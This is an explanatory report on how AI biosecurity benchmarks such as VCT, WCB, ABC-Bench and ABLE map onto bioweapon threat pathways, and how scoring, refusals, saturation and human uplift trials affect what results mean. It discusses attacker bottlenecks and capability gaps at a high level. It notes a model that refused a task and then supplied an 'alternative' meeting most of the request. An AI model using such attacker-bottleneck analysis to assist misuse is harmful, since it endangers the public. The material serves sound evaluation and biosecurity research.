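An existing test is inexpensive to use, its questions are often public, and older models have usually been tested on it, so a developer can see a trend. It may also measure something an attacker needs. But biology is so broad that a developer who starts with a score can loosely link nearly any biology test to some step in a threat pathway. Developers can check for this by asking whether they would have chosen the test if they had started with the threat model and known of no existing benchmarks.

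A benchmark's relevance to a threat can also be argued carefully after the benchmark is built. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to existing tests. This statistical method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. They found that many questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". The method can identify the questions on which new models have improved, but it can't show that those questions matter to an attacker, so their relevance is still theorized.

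In practice, the two methods mix. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) starts with three threat scenarios: easier access to known agents, enhancement of existing ones and development of new ones. It acknowledges leaving out several capabilities that its evaluators thought could significantly help an attacker, including autonomous biological research, because no standardized benchmark for them existed. The available benchmarks therefore determined which part of the threat the evaluators measured.

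The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's safety framework to a coding model, presents public benchmarks such as LAB-Bench alongside private ones whose tasks correspond directly to harmful agents or to "intentional proxies" of them. This separation lets readers give the private results more weight if the developer explains the correspondence. Ackerman's team instead started with a top-down hierarchy of tasks and kept existing questions only if they fit a task in it. The source of a question therefore matters less than whether someone has linked it to a task in the threat pathway and checked that link.

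### How designers justify a proxy

Almost every biological benchmark at some point uses a harmless task as a proxy for a dangerous one, and the designer has to justify trusting it. The usual justification is that both tasks require the same skill. For example, someone who can work out why one laboratory procedure failed can probably do the same for a similar procedure. This inference is unreliable if the dangerous task has a difficulty that the proxy lacks, or if the model can pass the proxy without using the skill, such as by remembering a published answer.

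*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) uses a threat model in which a person with some life-science background, but without the expertise to run specialized biological design software, gets an AI agent to run it. In one task, agents had to reproduce results from a scientific paper using the software that accompanied it. The researchers first removed the relevant data tables from both the paper and the software so that agents could not copy the numbers.

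A laboratory trial gives more direct evidence of a shared skill. One task in ABC-Bench is to write code that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA by a standard method. Liu and colleagues ran a model's code on a real robot, with control DNA from a commercial kit, and all three attempts worked. That was a better success rate than in the simulation used for the benchmark. They suspect this is because the models often did not test their own code in the simulation, whereas in the laboratory a human assistant kept returning error messages until the code ran. The computer-based proxy was therefore the harder test in this case, contrary to the usual assumption that such proxies make a model look more useful than it would be at the bench. However, three attempts are very few, and the skilled assistant supplied persistence that a novice might lack.

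Designers also substitute a harmless organism or molecule for a dangerous one. Pannu and colleagues note that the US government has asked for such "peaceful proxy" evaluations because laboratory tests of dangerous designs could cause accidents. Ackerman and colleagues warn that the substitution can mislead. There is generally less public information on laboratory work with a tightly controlled organism than with a common one, but there may be more on its history as a weapon. Because a model's training data would reflect these differences, nobody can predict whether the model would do better or worse with the real organism. Their own prompts therefore refer to real agents, which they consider acceptable because the benchmark comes without an answer key, so publishing a prompt reveals less.

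The results from Lee and colleagues support the warning. They gave agents the same redesign task for a harmless fluorescent protein and for a viral protein, and the agents completed it more reliably for one than for the other. Part of the difference was unrelated to danger, since the data for the fluorescent protein were simpler and all in one place, and the software came with a tutorial on that protein. Models also declined more often when a task involved viral proteins. A developer who had tested only the fluorescent protein could not have separated these effects. Using several stand-ins, some well documented and others obscure, would at least show how much the choice of stand-in affects the results.

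When neither argument is available, designers rely on experts' opinion that a proxy is close enough. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody on their project had ever planned or carried out a biological attack. The participants reasoned from past cases, and a determined attacker may find a route that none of them imagined. Experts may also be poor judges of where a beginner would get stuck, because they no longer notice what they do by habit. The non-expert query writers partly make up for that, although a graduate student working for a research project is less adversarial than a real attacker.

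SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* points out a newer problem with relying on expert judgement. Scientists have so far written the questions and checked the answers, but they cannot do this once models outperform the best of them. Test designers might instead use problems that no expert can solve but whose solutions a computer or an experiment can check. Such problems are easier to find in molecular design than in, say, coaching a beginner through a failed procedure, so the need to check answers could lead designers to test some steps more than others.

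### Choices that change what a result means

Two teams could start from the same step and proxy and still produce scores with different implications. In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that choices in defining, designing, running, scoring and documenting an evaluation shape what its results imply about risk, and that evaluators often leave these choices implicit. They focus on AI agents that carry out scientific work in many stages, and evaluating such agents involves far more choices than a quiz does. The study by Lee and colleagues, from an overlapping team at the research organization RAND, illustrates several of these choices.

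Deriving a benchmark starts with defining the capability. That study tests prerequisites, namely whether an agent can pick suitable software and operate it at a basic level. It does not test whether an agent can design a working protein, and the researchers never checked whether any of the proteins would function. They scored the agents on workflow to separate the agents' skill from the software's quality. A high score therefore suggests only that one obstacle for the novice is shrinking.

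The design of the questions matters too. In the software-selection part, many models scored around 80% on plain questions about what a program does, and all of them did worse on questions set in a realistic design scenario. The researchers caution that they wrote separate questions for the two sets. The scenario questions may therefore have been harder, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that models struggle to apply what they know.

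How evaluators run a test can change the result as much as the test's content. Models from the leading companies often refused the riskier questions, or an external filter blocked them. Counting refusals as failures can hide what a model knows, but excluding them may leave a score based on the milder questions. The researchers also gave some agents more biological detail, to imitate a more knowledgeable user, but this did not reliably help. This matters for the threat model because it suggests that a user's knowledge of biology may affect an agent's success less than expected.

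The same performance can produce very different scores depending on the scoring rule. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of five parts of a task, independently of the others. With partial credit for each part, its average score is 90%. If only a complete run counts, it succeeds 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. If it gets three tries and needs one complete run, it succeeds about 93% of the time. The 59% figure suits an actor who has one chance, perhaps because materials are scarce. The 93% figure suits someone who can repeat the work cheaply and recognize a success, which a novice may be unable to do. The partial-credit score is useful for tracking progress but doesn't correspond to any particular actor.

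Unless the evaluator documents which of these rules applied, a reader can't tell which interpretation is right. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), an overview of a project to make such evaluations comparable, draws a related distinction between what was evaluated and what the findings can establish. For instance, results for a model on its own do not automatically apply to the same model with tools.

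### Which capabilities should come first?

Designers can't cover every step for every actor, so they have to prioritize. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (*PLOS Computational Biology*, 2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues would put high-consequence capabilities first, meaning those that could help create an agent transmissible enough to cause a pandemic in people or a similar event in animals or plants. An attack with a toxin or a non-transmissible agent can be terrible, but it is self-limiting, unlike a pandemic. They acknowledge that this departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which gives more attention to common, smaller accidents.

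Comparing expected deaths favors starting with pandemics. Suppose, with invented figures, that a limited attack would kill 100 people and a pandemic would kill a million. A model that raised the chance of the limited attack by ten percentage points would add ten expected deaths, and so would a model that raised the chance of the pandemic by one in 100,000. No benchmark could detect so small a change, so the case for this order rests on the size of the harm, and tests can't confirm that the order is right.

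Ackerman and colleagues, by contrast, stress unskilled actors, who are more likely to attack and can still do substantial harm. The two groups disagree partly because they consider different kinds of models. Pannu and colleagues write mainly about models trained on biological data, whose most likely misuse is in design, while the Ackerman team's prompts are for general language models that anyone can consult.

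They differ more sharply over method. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to test "capabilities, not specific pathogens or threat scenarios". They take their capabilities from US policy on dual-use research, research that could serve both good and harmful ends. Lists of pathogens go out of date as biologists learn to combine traits from different organisms, and they consider it futile to predict exactly how a terrorist would misuse biology. A test built around one imagined plot becomes useless if attackers choose another. Ackerman's team guarded against this to some extent by asking for tasks that would remain stable for years and for queries that named no agent.

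Bottlenecks differ between actors, so readers cannot tell whether a capability addresses one without knowing who would use it. Designers can sensibly start with a list of high-consequence capabilities, provided they then work out who could use each one and what else that person would need.

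## Which steps do the benchmarks in use test, and which do they leave out?

Most of the benchmarks in use test either whether a model can explain why laboratory work has failed or whether it can do the computer work involved in designing DNA or proteins. In the Frontier Model Forum's list, these abilities belong mainly to the build and design steps. The benchmarks seldom cover obtaining materials, producing an agent in quantity or releasing it, and nearly all are about biology rather than chemistry.

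| Benchmark | Format | What it stands for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 408 on chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, at no particular step | Textbook-style questions, far from practical work |
| LAB-Bench | Multiple-choice questions on protocols, sequences, cloning and figures | Skills of a biology research assistant | Not designed to measure misuse |
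| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer questions | Fixing published laboratory procedures (build) | An actor could look up the correct procedure |
| OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set | 60 multiple-choice questions | Know-how at all five stages of OpenAI's version of the pathway | About 12 questions per stage |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short-answer questions on 52 unpublished procedures | Hands-on troubleshooting (build) | An expert has already described the failure |
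| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 322 questions, some with images | Troubleshooting virology experiments (build) | Viruses only, and no manual skill |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Text-only questions | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs (build) | Not specific to misuse |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Text-only questions | Laboratory work on pathogens of high concern (build) | Written advice only |
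| World-Class Bio (WCB) | 96 open-response questions | Knowledge held by a handful of specialists | Broad biology, at no particular step |
| ABC-Bench | Three tasks for AI agents | Designing and assembling DNA | Mostly coding |
| ABLE | Nine tasks for AI agents | Redesigning a protein with biological AI tools (design) | No laboratory test of the designs |
| ReproBAIT | Tasks for AI agents | Rebuilding a published biological AI tool from its paper | Several removes from a weapon |

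### Quiz questions and laboratory procedures

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has the weakest link to any particular step. Its designers built it to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information, so its questions had to cover that information but didn't need to resemble an attacker's work. Epoch AI thought many of the questions read like a science quiz.

ProtocolQA is the part of LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's general test of research skills, that comes closest to a threat pathway. It tests whether a model can fix mistakes deliberately added to public laboratory protocols. Epoch AI doubted that these artificial mistakes resemble real ones and pointed out that an attacker could simply read the correct protocol.

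Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. In June 2025, Epoch AI judged them largely saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. That year, *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* compared 27 models on eight benchmarks, including parts of WMDP and LAB-Bench, and found that the best models outperformed human experts on several of the hardest.

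OpenAI, however, uses an open-ended version of ProtocolQA with 108 questions. It gave this version to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, and set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 54%. OpenAI reported 43.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 41.4% for that model in September, or 45.4% if refusals count as correct. Models that could pick the right fix from a list still could not produce it as often as a strong expert, which suggests that the original was saturated in large part because of its format.

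OpenAI's own TroubleshootingBench gives the opposite result. Scientists wrote out procedures they had used, changing several steps in any that came from a publication, then introduced subtle errors and described what went wrong. This should be harder than ProtocolQA, whose errors OpenAI calls "egregious", and human experts did find it harder. The 80th percentile among 12 of them was 36.4%. But Sol scored 48.0% and Astra 48.4%, slightly more than either scored on ProtocolQA.

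A developer who ran only ProtocolQA would conclude that Astra troubleshoots worse than a strong expert, while running only TroubleshootingBench would lead to the opposite conclusion. Different experts took the two tests, and the grading may have been stricter on one, so the difference may reveal little about biology. It still suggests that nobody should treat "troubleshooting" as one skill with a single expert level.

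OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set, made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, is unusual in covering the whole pathway. Its questions are meant to have answers known only to people who work in the field or have tried the procedure. It has 60 questions across five stages, or about 12 per stage, so one question changes a stage's score by about eight percentage points. OpenAI reports only the overall score, so readers can't tell at which stages a model is strong.

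Refusals make even that score hard to interpret. Astra got 63.3%, or 90.0% with refusals and deliberately incomplete answers counted as correct. On 60 questions, that means 38 right answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and six wrong answers. Leaving out the 16 would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. The threshold is 80%, based on the experts' most common answer to each question, so whether Astra passes depends on how those 16 are counted. OpenAI uses the highest figure, which is the cautious choice, but the true score could be anywhere between 63% and 90%.

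### The Virology Capabilities Test

VCT seems more relevant to real threats than the older question sets. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, aiming at practical knowledge that people rarely publish. SecureBio, the nonprofit that runs the test, chose virology methods with both beneficial and harmful uses and left out overtly hazardous material. It also left out general laboratory methods, which would have made the test easier to pass without knowing about viruses. Epoch AI considered VCT much more informative about real-world risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench.

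Each question describes a laboratory scenario and gives four to ten statements about it. The test-taker gets credit only for choosing every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists, who had internet access and answered questions from their own specialties, averaged 22.1%. When SecureBio and its collaborators released the test in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

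The scoring rule explains part of the experts' low average. Suppose a question has six statements and a person judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. That person gets the whole question right 0.78⁶ ≈ 23% of the time, which is close to the experts' average. Someone who is right about each statement 90% of the time gets 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%, close to the 53.5% that SecureBio measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. On these assumptions, raising the accuracy of each judgment from 78% to 90% more than doubles the score.

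The relevant comparison depends on how the actor would use the model. A person who asks about one suspected cause at a time would notice only the smaller difference. But if a single wrong condition makes an experiment fail, the person needs every judgment to be right, and the larger difference is the better guide. VCT cannot show which comparison applies, because it presents each question once and allows no follow-up. Cai names this single-turn format as a limitation of the test in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work.

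Two evaluators can also get different results from it. In OpenAI's own runs, Sol scored 55.5% and Astra 55.8%. SecureBio measured 53.5% for Sol and 57.8% for Astra, its highest score so far. OpenAI used 350 questions for Sol and 322 for Astra, and the two organizations treat refusals differently. A gap of a few points between models' scores from different reports is therefore weak evidence of a difference in capability.

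### SecureBio's newer knowledge tests

SecureBio has since built three more question sets. Cai says SecureBio wants each test to measure one specific capability, so that evaluators can combine tests into a suite for a particular route of attack and recombine them if the threat changes. This is close to the top-down method, but some of the work remains useful if the threat model changes.

MBCT covers everyday techniques that a panel of experts considered essential to any molecular biology laboratory. It is relevant to the novice threat model because a novice, like any first-year student, lacks these skills, but the questions have no special connection to weapons. HPCT covers practical work on a few human pathogens that another expert panel thought especially likely to be misused, so it is the closest of SecureBio's tests in subject matter to an attacker's work. WCB asks about matters that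 only a handful of people in the world know, and graders mark the written answers against lists of things that must and must not appear.

WCB is the closest of these benchmarks to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns replacing scarce specialists. Its 96 questions cover experimental design, inference across species and specialized mechanisms, but SecureBio doesn't assign them to steps.

The table gives SecureBio's scores for three successive OpenAI flagship models, all from 2026.

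| Test | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | 53.5% | 57.8% |
| MBCT | 56.2% | 60.0% | – |
| HPCT | 64.7% | 68.4% | 65.9% |
| WCB | 53.2% | 68.3% | 61.6% |

In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol set new records on three of the four tests and outscored every human expert on all four. The experts often answered only a subset of the questions, so this compares Sol with individual experts on their own subsets rather than on the full test.

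The columns are not strictly comparable. Sol's figures come from its strongest configurations, while the GPT-5.5 figures come from a version SecureBio tested before release. For WCB, the later report gives GPT-5.5 59.7% rather than 53.2%. Sol's gain on that test is therefore nine points when measured against 59.7% and fifteen when measured against 53.2%.

When SecureBio compared Sol and Astra directly in September, Astra matched Sol on HPCT and scored six points lower on WCB, although it was the more capable model overall. The latest assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2, continues this pattern. It found "mixed changes" from earlier models rather than a distinct step up in biology. Either the newest models have gained little in this kind of knowledge, or the tests no longer detect the gains well.

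### Tests of what agents can do

SecureBio has shifted much of its effort from testing whether models know an answer to testing whether they can carry out a task. Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describes the aim as moving beyond "does the model know biology" to whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

Of the agent tests, ABC-Bench is the most explicit about which steps it covers. Each of its three tasks corresponds to part of a route to a hazardous DNA sequence. In the first, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence. The second, which involves a robot, covers the joining itself. The third belongs to a separate category of tests, which measure whether a model could help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, rather than its skill in producing anything.

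Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a PhD or similar experience and at least two years of Python programming, and gave each person up to five hours per task. On the design task, 12 people averaged 0.33 out of 1, while the eight models' averages ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. On the robot task, nine people averaged 0.20, and the models' averages ranged from 0.51 to 1.00.

These margins probably overstate the models' advantage in biology, because the tasks also measure programming, which models do very well. Biologists normally design pieces of DNA by hand or with a dedicated program instead of writing code, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the format may have held their experts back. They corrected simple syntax errors before scoring, but logic errors remained.

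For a novice who can't program, the combination may still be the right thing to measure, because an agent that does both jobs removes two obstacles, provided the novice has a robot to run the code. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* calls the benchmark's coverage "a narrow slice" of what someone would need to acquire and deploy a dangerous pathogen, and says the results do not show that AI has definitively made weapons easier to develop.

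Claude Opus 4.6 scored a perfect 1.00 on the design task, but it refused more than half of the attempts, and Liu and colleagues leave refusals out of the average.

ABLE covers a longer workflow, in which an agent redesigns a protein with the help of specialized biological AI models. One of its nine tasks is to produce a plan, and the other eight cover stages from finding a known structure to ranking finished designs. Because the tasks belong to a single workflow, the results can show where an agent gets stuck. SecureBio has human baselines for only three of the tasks. Scoring relies on reference answers and on software that estimates whether a design would work, without anyone making the protein.

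GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results yet on every ABLE task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning task. GPT-5.5's responses to that task all included a refusal, but many then offered an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original request. Evaluators who discard such runs lose evidence of capability. They also overlook the information the model provided if they count the runs as safe.

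ReproBAIT tests whether an agent can rebuild a published biological AI tool from its scientific paper. The score is the share of the original tool's performance that the rebuilt version recovers, so the benchmark compares the agent's work with the original tool rather than with a person's work. Sol recovered 82% on average in SecureBio's July report. In September, OpenAI reported 69% for Sol and 83% for a version of Astra without trained refusals, on the same six tasks. The two figures for Sol evidently reflect different conditions, so only the comparison within September is evidence of progress.

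ReproBAIT is relevant mostly for what it implies about access controls. If an agent can rebuild a tool from its description, keeping the tool private offers less protection. But a rebuilt tool only helps with design, and the actor would still have to know what to design and be able to make it.

SecureBio's scientists also questioned Sol directly. According to OpenAI's summary, they thought the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. The thresholds do not describe such experts, since CB-1 refers to an undergraduate and CB-2 to a well-funded team. The coding tasks in ABC-Bench and ABLE may represent these experts better than either of those actors, because they test the skill the experts lack.

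SecureBio also publishes results from BioTIER, a safeguard evaluation that readers might mistake for a capability test. It uses 542 prompts to measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones. Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

### What saturation hides

Benchmarks saturate one question at a time. Item response theory, the method used in the study by Ellison and colleagues, shows this. Psychologists developed it for human exams. According to Ai2, an AI research institute, it considers both how difficult each question is and how well the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

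One common version gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. The larger a is, the more sharply the chance rises with ability around that point.

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 questions, all with a = 2. Eighty are easy (b = −1) and 20 are hard (b = 1.5). An older model has ability 1 and a newer one has ability 2.

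| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance on each easy question | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Chance on each hard question | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| Expected score out of 100 | 83.9 | 94.4 |

The newer model gets almost three times as many of the 20 hard questions right, and these questions account for about nine of the ten and a half points gained. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that the benchmark was nearly saturated and that little had changed. If the hard questions test a bottleneck, that reader would miss the most important change.

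In their August 2026 study for RAND, Ellison and colleagues asked what AI can do now that it could not do before. They paired the method with an interpretive taxonomy, because the statistics identify which tasks separate models but not what those tasks have in common. Much as in the invented example, they found that a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separates models, and that the recent gains are mostly in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk.

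This finding makes flat scores less reassuring, because a benchmark can look saturated while results on the part that matters are still changing. Developers can respond by reporting results on the questions that still distinguish between models, instead of an average dominated by questions every model gets right.

The method is limited for threat models because it estimates difficulty from the answers of AI models, whereas a bottleneck is a step at which people fail. Difficulty for people and for models can differ. Experts found TroubleshootingBench harder than ProtocolQA, but the models did not. A question that every model answers correctly may still concern something that stops most novices. Such a question no longer helps to compare models, but concern should not fall just because every model now has the capability it represents.

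Giving each model a single ability score is another simplification. A new model might improve greatly at writing code and not at all at virology, and one score would not show the difference. Ai2 has developed a version that estimates several abilities separately. SecureBio's public dashboard combines its results into one "Bio Capabilities Index". SecureBio intends the dashboard partly as a way to detect saturation, and an index is convenient for following a trend, but two models with the same index could help at different steps.

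Results from other fields suggest that long benchmarks are often redundant. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied the method to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, answered by 192 models, and could predict performance from 1–3% of the questions. If biology benchmarks are similar, a developer would learn very little from several hundred more questions of a familiar kind, and more from a few questions about an untested step.

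Developers also use "saturation" loosely. OpenAI says that TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation, although Astra answers only 48% of the questions correctly, or 63% if refusals count as correct. OpenAI is concerned because Sol scored below GPT-5.5, which it thinks could be noise on a test that no longer measures progress. That is plausible, since sampling error on 156 questions is about four percentage points. But scores can also level off because the models have stopped improving at the skill, or because they refuse more often, as Astra did on some of these tests. OpenAI is considering retiring the test, and it would be worth finding out first which explanation is right.

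VCT still separates models and remains useful for tracking progress, as its best score has risen by 14 points since April 2025. But it is no longer useful for ruling anything out, because every recent OpenAI flagship scores far above the expert threshold of 31%, and another few points would not change any decision that depends on that threshold.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The most obvious omission is physical laboratory work, because the question sets provide no evidence about the manual skill it requires. Epoch AI calls this skill "somatic tacit knowledge" and notes that skeptics regard it as a main reason to doubt that chatbots will produce bioweapons. Epoch AI thinks the skeptics may overstate the point, because expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill well above other obstacles.

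Automation might make some manual skill unnecessary, and evaluators have begun to test that. ABC-Bench includes a robot task, and OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 includes a test by Sequitur Research, quoted by Turner, of how much of a laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan checks on the results, all in simulation. A simulation can show whether the model chooses sensible actions, but it includes only the problems with real equipment and living material that its designers thought of.

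Acquisition is thinly covered too. Virologists quoted by Epoch AI say that a suitable laboratory is expensive to assemble and "difficult to acquire without being noticed". Epoch AI found that, as of mid-2025, evaluations tested access to such infrastructure marginally at best. Liu and colleagues list buying materials as a relevant capability that ABC-Bench does not yet test. The prompts that Ackerman's team derived from its hierarchy of tasks do include acquisition, as one of nine categories, but that pilot covers only bacterial weapons.

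One practical reason for the gap is that an expert can check the answer to a question about a failed procedure, while the success of a plan to obtain equipment depends on how suppliers and officials react. Some people also already have access to a laboratory, as Epoch AI points out, and acquisition may not be a bottleneck for them. The omission matters most in threat models where the actor starts with nothing.

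The benchmarks give even less attention to producing an agent in quantity and releasing it. SecureBio's tests concentrate on bench methods and design, and none is about large-scale production or release. OpenAI's 60 tacit-knowledge questions span the whole pathway, so only about a dozen can concern any one stage. A model could therefore get top marks on nearly every benchmark in the table, and evaluators would still know almost nothing about how useful it is in the later steps. The CB-1 threshold covers deployment as well as production, so part of it has no corresponding test.

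The steps that benchmarks cover least are especially important for chemical weapons, because the harm from a chemical or toxin depends on how much of it the attacker can make and disperse. An attacker might not need much of an agent that spreads from person to person, since it multiplies on its own.

The benchmarks also cover chemistry less than any other subject. Of those in the table, only WMDP has a chemical section, and its 408 multiple-choice questions have the same weaknesses as the rest. SecureBio's tests do not fill the gap because the organization works on biological risk.

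All ten evaluations that the GPT-6 Astra report lists for the joint category are biological, because OpenAI uses biology tests as indicators for chemistry too. The same appears to be true of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on October 30. OpenAI measures the model's skill in medicinal chemistry as a beneficial capability, but the tests the addendum names under "Biological and Chemical" risk cover virology, laboratory protocols, proteins and similar topics.

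## Do scores on these benchmarks predict help in the real world?

A benchmark can cover the right step and still mislead if people using a high-scoring model do no better at that step than people without it. Only trials with human participants can show whether this is the case. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) brings together hundreds of papers, mostly to examine how benchmark scores relate to real-world risk and what work remains. Few trials test this relationship directly, and their results differ, partly because they tested different steps.

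### The skeptical case

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) thought the field had neither a sound account of how AI would raise the risk of a biological attack nor a robust way to test it.

They examined most closely the claim that language models give attackers information and help them plan. They argued that information matters mostly at an early stage. An attacker still has to get materials, do skilled laboratory work and release the result, and they knew of no study that linked better information from a model to success at any of those later steps. They wanted researchers to analyze the whole chain instead of only a model's knowledge of biology.

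Peppin and colleagues criticized the existing studies as few, small and sparsely reported. An early classroom exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show that the students would have learned less from a search engine. The studies that compared models with the internet found no statistically significant difference. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but they called it irresponsible to dismiss the possibility altogether.

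That conclusion is stronger than their own criticism supports. If the trials were too small and immature to show that models helped, they also could not rule it out. The missing link to later steps is the more lasting objection, because a larger study of the same kind would still lack it.

Epoch AI similarly judged in June 2025 that the tests then in use, which largely left out manual skill and access to a laboratory, were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But it drew a different practical conclusion, that Anthropic was largely justified in applying stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because the same tests could not rule out the danger.

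Epoch AI also warned that laboratory trials would have their own problems. A trial may overstate the risk if its task is too simple, or if the organizers supply equipment that a real attacker would struggle to get. It may understate the risk if it is much shorter than a real attempt, or if the participants are less determined than an attacker.

### SecureBio's hierarchy of evidence

SecureBio builds many of the benchmarks in question, so it has a stake in the answer. But SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* concedes a good deal to the skeptics, including that the link between scores and potential harm is "poorly understood". Its defense is that benchmarks are better than argument alone and far cheaper than trials. It ranks the evidence in four tiers, from weakest to strongest:

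1. Theoretical arguments, which draw on past weapons programs, interviews with experts and forecasts. They persuaded people to start studying the problem but will not convince a skeptic.
2. Evaluations of the model, from multiple-choice tests to long tasks in a simulated research environment.
3. Uplift studies in real laboratories.
4. Actual attacks or near misses that involved AI. Even these might not be conclusive, because investigators would have to establish that the attacker would have failed without it.

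A striking transcript of a model giving dangerous advice does not get a tier. SecureBio regards such demonstrations as a way to present evidence, and the evidence itself should rest on something more systematic.

Cost is central to the argument for benchmarks. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to rerun, while an uplift study large enough to be informative costs millions. Researchers might complete one such study a year, which is too slow for companies that release models every few months. SecureBio compares benchmarks to test-tube studies in drug development, which fall between reasoning about a drug and trying it on patients.

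A result from a higher tier is not always more useful. SecureBio points out that a trial with the wrong task, duration or participants may find nothing because its design "can't see the risk", and that readers may mistake the null result for evidence of safety. Even a good trial with novices will not persuade an official who worries mainly about people with some training.

SecureBio's most useful proposal is to connect the second and third tiers through what it calls "correlates of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research, where an easily measured immune response can stand in for protection against disease. Researchers would record how participants used the models during a trial and identify where a model helped or misled them. They would then check whether the models show the same strengths and weaknesses on benchmark questions about those points. If so, developers could use the questions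 to estimate how much a newer model would help, without repeating the trial.

A correlation between benchmark scores and real-world help might not last. Coding agents spread rapidly once they became good enough for many real tasks, and SecureBio thinks AI's usefulness in biology could jump in the same way. A relationship measured on weaker models could then badly underestimate how much stronger models help.

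### Trials of written plans

The cheapest human trials ask people to write a plan for an attack and have experts grade it. RAND published one such exercise in 2024, in which 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and language models worked in 15 teams. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model from the summer of 2023. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, which means chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the one observed.

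Benchmark scores would have predicted this result, since models were mostly below human experts on biology tests in early 2023. But with only 15 teams, the agreement means little. Even if the teams were split equally between conditions, a trial of that size could reliably detect only a difference of at least about one and a half times the typical spread between teams, so it would probably have missed a moderate benefit. OpenAI's study of GPT-4, also from 2024, had 50 biology PhDs and 50 students, and it too found no significant increase. Neither result is much evidence about models released since.

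Anthropic later got a different result with stronger models. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefense experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer errors that would have made the plan fail.

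Over the preceding year, Claude's VCT score rose from below the expert average to well above it, and the plans in the trial improved too. This does not show that VCT is a good guide to how much a model helps with planning an acquisition, which was the subject of the trial. VCT covers problems at the laboratory bench, and almost any measure of general ability was rising over the same period.

The size of the benefit is also hard to judge. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic had not published the rubric or the range of possible scores. Anthropic had set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the internet group's score. That group scored 25%, so the threshold, taken literally, would require a score of 125%.

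Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, published a much larger planning trial in July 2026. It had 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios and tested a model Amazon had not yet released. For the biological and chemical scenarios, participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. They played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties.

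One group had only a search engine, and a second had the model from the start. A third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Each plan's score combined four to six ratings from experts who did not know which plans had involved the model. The researchers had defined "material uplift" beforehand as a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale on some measure, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions.

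Only the radiological plans met that standard. Technical and operational experts also estimated the chance that each model-assisted plan would succeed in delivering the weapon. The researchers averaged each group's estimates separately, and the lowest average for biology was 7%. In chemistry, the model improved the non-scientific parts of the revised plans but not their technical content.

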